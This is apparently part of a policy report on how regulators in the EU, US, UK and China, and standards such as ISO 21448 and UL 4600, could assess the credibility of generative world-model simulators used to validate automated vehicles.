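The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026, mainly to allow automated valet parking on a large scale. It removed the limit on how many vehicles with such systems an authority may approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The recitals of the draft, published by Europalov, also mention extra safety requirements for valet parking and definitions that match the UN's. These aims have little to do with learned simulators. Cars in a car park drive so slowly that a simulator has to predict only a few metres of braking.

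### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation but has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects after the cars are on the road. In July 2026, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. One proposed chapter covers "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies", according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the comment period runs until July 2027. That chapter could recommend a credibility assessment but couldn't require one, because the guidance is voluntary.

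Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving vehicles according to safety principles, which must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The government says it aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The UK also belongs to the 1958 agreement, so No. 185 will apply there unless the UK objects.

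China belongs to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country was preparing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### What the standards add

A regulation sets legal duties, while a standard describes accepted engineering practice, which manufacturers can use to show that they have met those duties. Four standards are particularly relevant:

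| Standard | What it covers | What it contributes to judging a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 | Safety evaluation based on scenarios, with a competent and careful human driver as the reference | Separates dangers that arise from perception, from other traffic and from vehicle control, each of which requires different things from a simulator |
| ISO 21448 | Dangers that arise without any fault, for example when low sun blinds a camera | Sorts scenarios into known and unknown, hazardous and not hazardous, and asks developers to reduce the hazardous ones |
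| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Sets expectations for training data, validation and monitoring of AI, and addresses confidence in development tools |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Asks for evidence and independent assessment of the whole argument, including the tools behind it |

The criticality step is based on an idea from ISO 26262, an older standard on faults in vehicle electronics. Under that standard, engineers assess whether a faulty development tool could introduce a defect or fail to detect one, and how likely somebody is to notice. A simulator that returns false passes fails to detect defects, and engineers are unlikely to notice. By this reasoning, a simulator that supports a safety claim needs a thorough assessment even though it is not installed in the car.

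ISO 21448 also shows a limit of testing in a learned simulator. A search finds only what the model can generate, so a long search without new discoveries doesn't show that few unknown hazards remain.

None of the four standards gives an accuracy figure that a simulator must reach. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing learned simulators, but it mainly covers AI in the vehicle. A developer could also follow its approach to training data when building a world model.

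### Can a generative world model meet these demands?

The developer of a generative model can meet the requirement to state its intended use by restricting it to, say, city driving in daylight at up to 50 km/h with rollouts of three seconds. Oefinger and colleagues' L2 level requires much the same.

A learned simulator can largely meet the demand for version control too. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 15 billion parameters, like GAIA-3, takes up 30 gigabytes, so keeping every version is easy. Repeating a test exactly is harder, because the model draws its futures at random. The EU annex allows random models, provided that testers can rerun them with the same result. A developer can save the random numbers along with the prompt, layout and settings. However, graphics processors may add up numbers in a different order on the second run, and the rounding differences can grow over a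 closed-loop rollout. Forcing a fixed order solves this but usually slows the model down.

Documenting the data is harder for models with general pre-training. comma.ai can trace its recordings to cars running its own software, but Waymo's model also draws on the videos used to train Genie 3. Even a complete list of those videos wouldn't show which ones influenced how the model depicts wet roads, or whether those videos showed wet roads correctly.

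Verification assumes that engineers know the right answer to some calculations. In a hand-built simulator, the stopping distance in the braking example follows from a formula, and any other result points to a bug. A learned simulator generates images of the street, and no formula gives the right next image. A developer can still measure where the car stops in the generated video and check that braking harder makes it stop sooner. These checks cover some of the model's behaviour but can't show that its calculations are sound in general.

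Validation against physical tests requires tests that the manufacturer can carry out. Manufacturers can physically test emergency braking or a dummy crossing the road, so a generative model can be validated on those scenarios like any other simulator. They can't do this for the elephant in Waymo's demonstration, and it is difficult wherever the result depends on how real people would respond to a new driving policy. Hand-built simulators have the same problem, but their parts can be checked separately, which can support an argument that the combination works. AlpaSim keeps some of this advantage because its vehicle model is separate, so only the image generator and the traffic need to be validated by other means.

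The uncertainty step is also harder. In the braking example, the manufacturer could lower the tyre grip and recalculate the stopping distance. A video model has no setting for tyre grip, only a text prompt for a wet road, and the largest uncertainty lies in what the model learned. An ensemble can underestimate this uncertainty if its models make the same mistakes. Paired tests avoid having to trace each source of error. The 1.4-metre limit from the earlier conformal prediction example could serve as the safety margin required by the EU procedure, with the same caveats.

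Finally, retraining makes it harder to keep an assessment valid. If an engineer changes only the rain in a hand-built simulator, most of the other validation still applies. Retraining a world model can change all of its parameters, so it may depict rain better but predict braking worse. The developer then has to rerun all the simulated tests in the comparison, though the track results remain usable as long as the policy is the same. But a developer who keeps retraining until the model matches the same 99 track tests has fitted the model to those tests and needs new ones.

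### Who checks the developer's own claims?

In a credibility assessment, the manufacturer defines the intended use, chooses the measures and thresholds, selects the data and writes the report. It could follow every step and still choose a measure that makes its simulator look good. In Oefinger and colleagues' experiment, for instance, Vista scored better on visual quality, but Epona followed commands better.

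Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, raised this concern about safety cases in general when it commented on the UN draft. It warned that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and the manufacturer alone would then decide whether a car is safe enough. It asked NHTSA to evaluate safety claims itself or require independent experts to do so. It supported much of the draft, including the requirement for a safety case, and its criticism was mainly about how the rules might work in the United States.

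The objection is weaker under type approval, because the assessor can audit the manufacturer's documents and demand tests. But the audit's value depends on how well the assessor can judge a learned model. An assessor who checks that each document exists, without choosing any of the comparisons, adds little to the manufacturer's declaration. The assessor would learn more by picking physical tests that the developer hasn't seen and comparing the results with the simulator's predictions.

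Data from cars in service could provide another check. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the distance driven and whether the car was outside its intended conditions, which would let regulators compare real failure rates with those predicted in the safety case. The UN group is also considering milder warning signs. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, the distance to the car ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The recordings included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which makes them useful for choosing what to monitor, but they don't show whether any simulator reproduces such events at the right rate.

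### The case for technology-neutral rules

The mandate for the next phase of the UN group's work requires proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral", meaning they should state what a system must achieve, not how engineers should build it. The group has taken this approach to these problems instead of writing special rules for generative simulators.

There are good reasons to keep the rules neutral about how a simulator is built. Simulators have changed quickly. GAIA-1 predicted tokens, but GAIA-2 used diffusion two years later. A rule written for one design could soon be out of date, or could discourage manufacturers from adopting a better one. Many simulators also combine hand-written and learned parts, so a regulator would have to decide where special rules for learned simulators begin. Neutral rules also avoid favouring hand-built simulators merely because engineers can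 read their code, which can still get the behaviour of other drivers wrong. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, praised the new rules for leaving room for innovation.

However, neutral rules can still require evidence that suits one technology better than another. Code verification is informative for a brake model made of equations, but much less so for a network with billions of parameters. To stay neutral without exempting learned models from the checks that don't fit them, the guidance could require the same result from every simulator, such as a measured rate of false passes within the declared use, and describe different ways to obtain it.

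The UN group will have chances to make such changes. It expects at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and must deliver its drafts by January 2029. In October 2026, it discussed a European Commission paper on the next steps for credibility and testing. Japan also proposed studying driving systems that use a single AI model, because their decisions are hard to reproduce and explain. Japan's proposal is about the software in the car, but the same concerns apply to a generative simulator. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, also describes the June rules as the start of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

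### Has any approval rested on a generative simulator?

There is no publicly known case of an authority approving a vehicle based on results from a learned world model. No authority can have granted an approval under Regulation No. 185 in 2026, because the regulation wasn't yet in force. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo's use of its world model doesn't amount to official acceptance of the model. Wayve offers GAIA-3 for validation, but that doesn't mean an authority has granted an approval based on its results.

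A manufacturer could have used a generative simulator to gain approval under the EU regulation without the public knowing. Manufacturers have to describe their test methods and tools in their application to the approval authority, but they don't have to publish that information. Even if a manufacturer announced this, outsiders would need to know what the simulator was used for. An authority might accept generated images as extra tests of pedestrian detection while relying on track tests for braking, which would be a much smaller step than relying on a generative model to determine whether the car avoids a collision.
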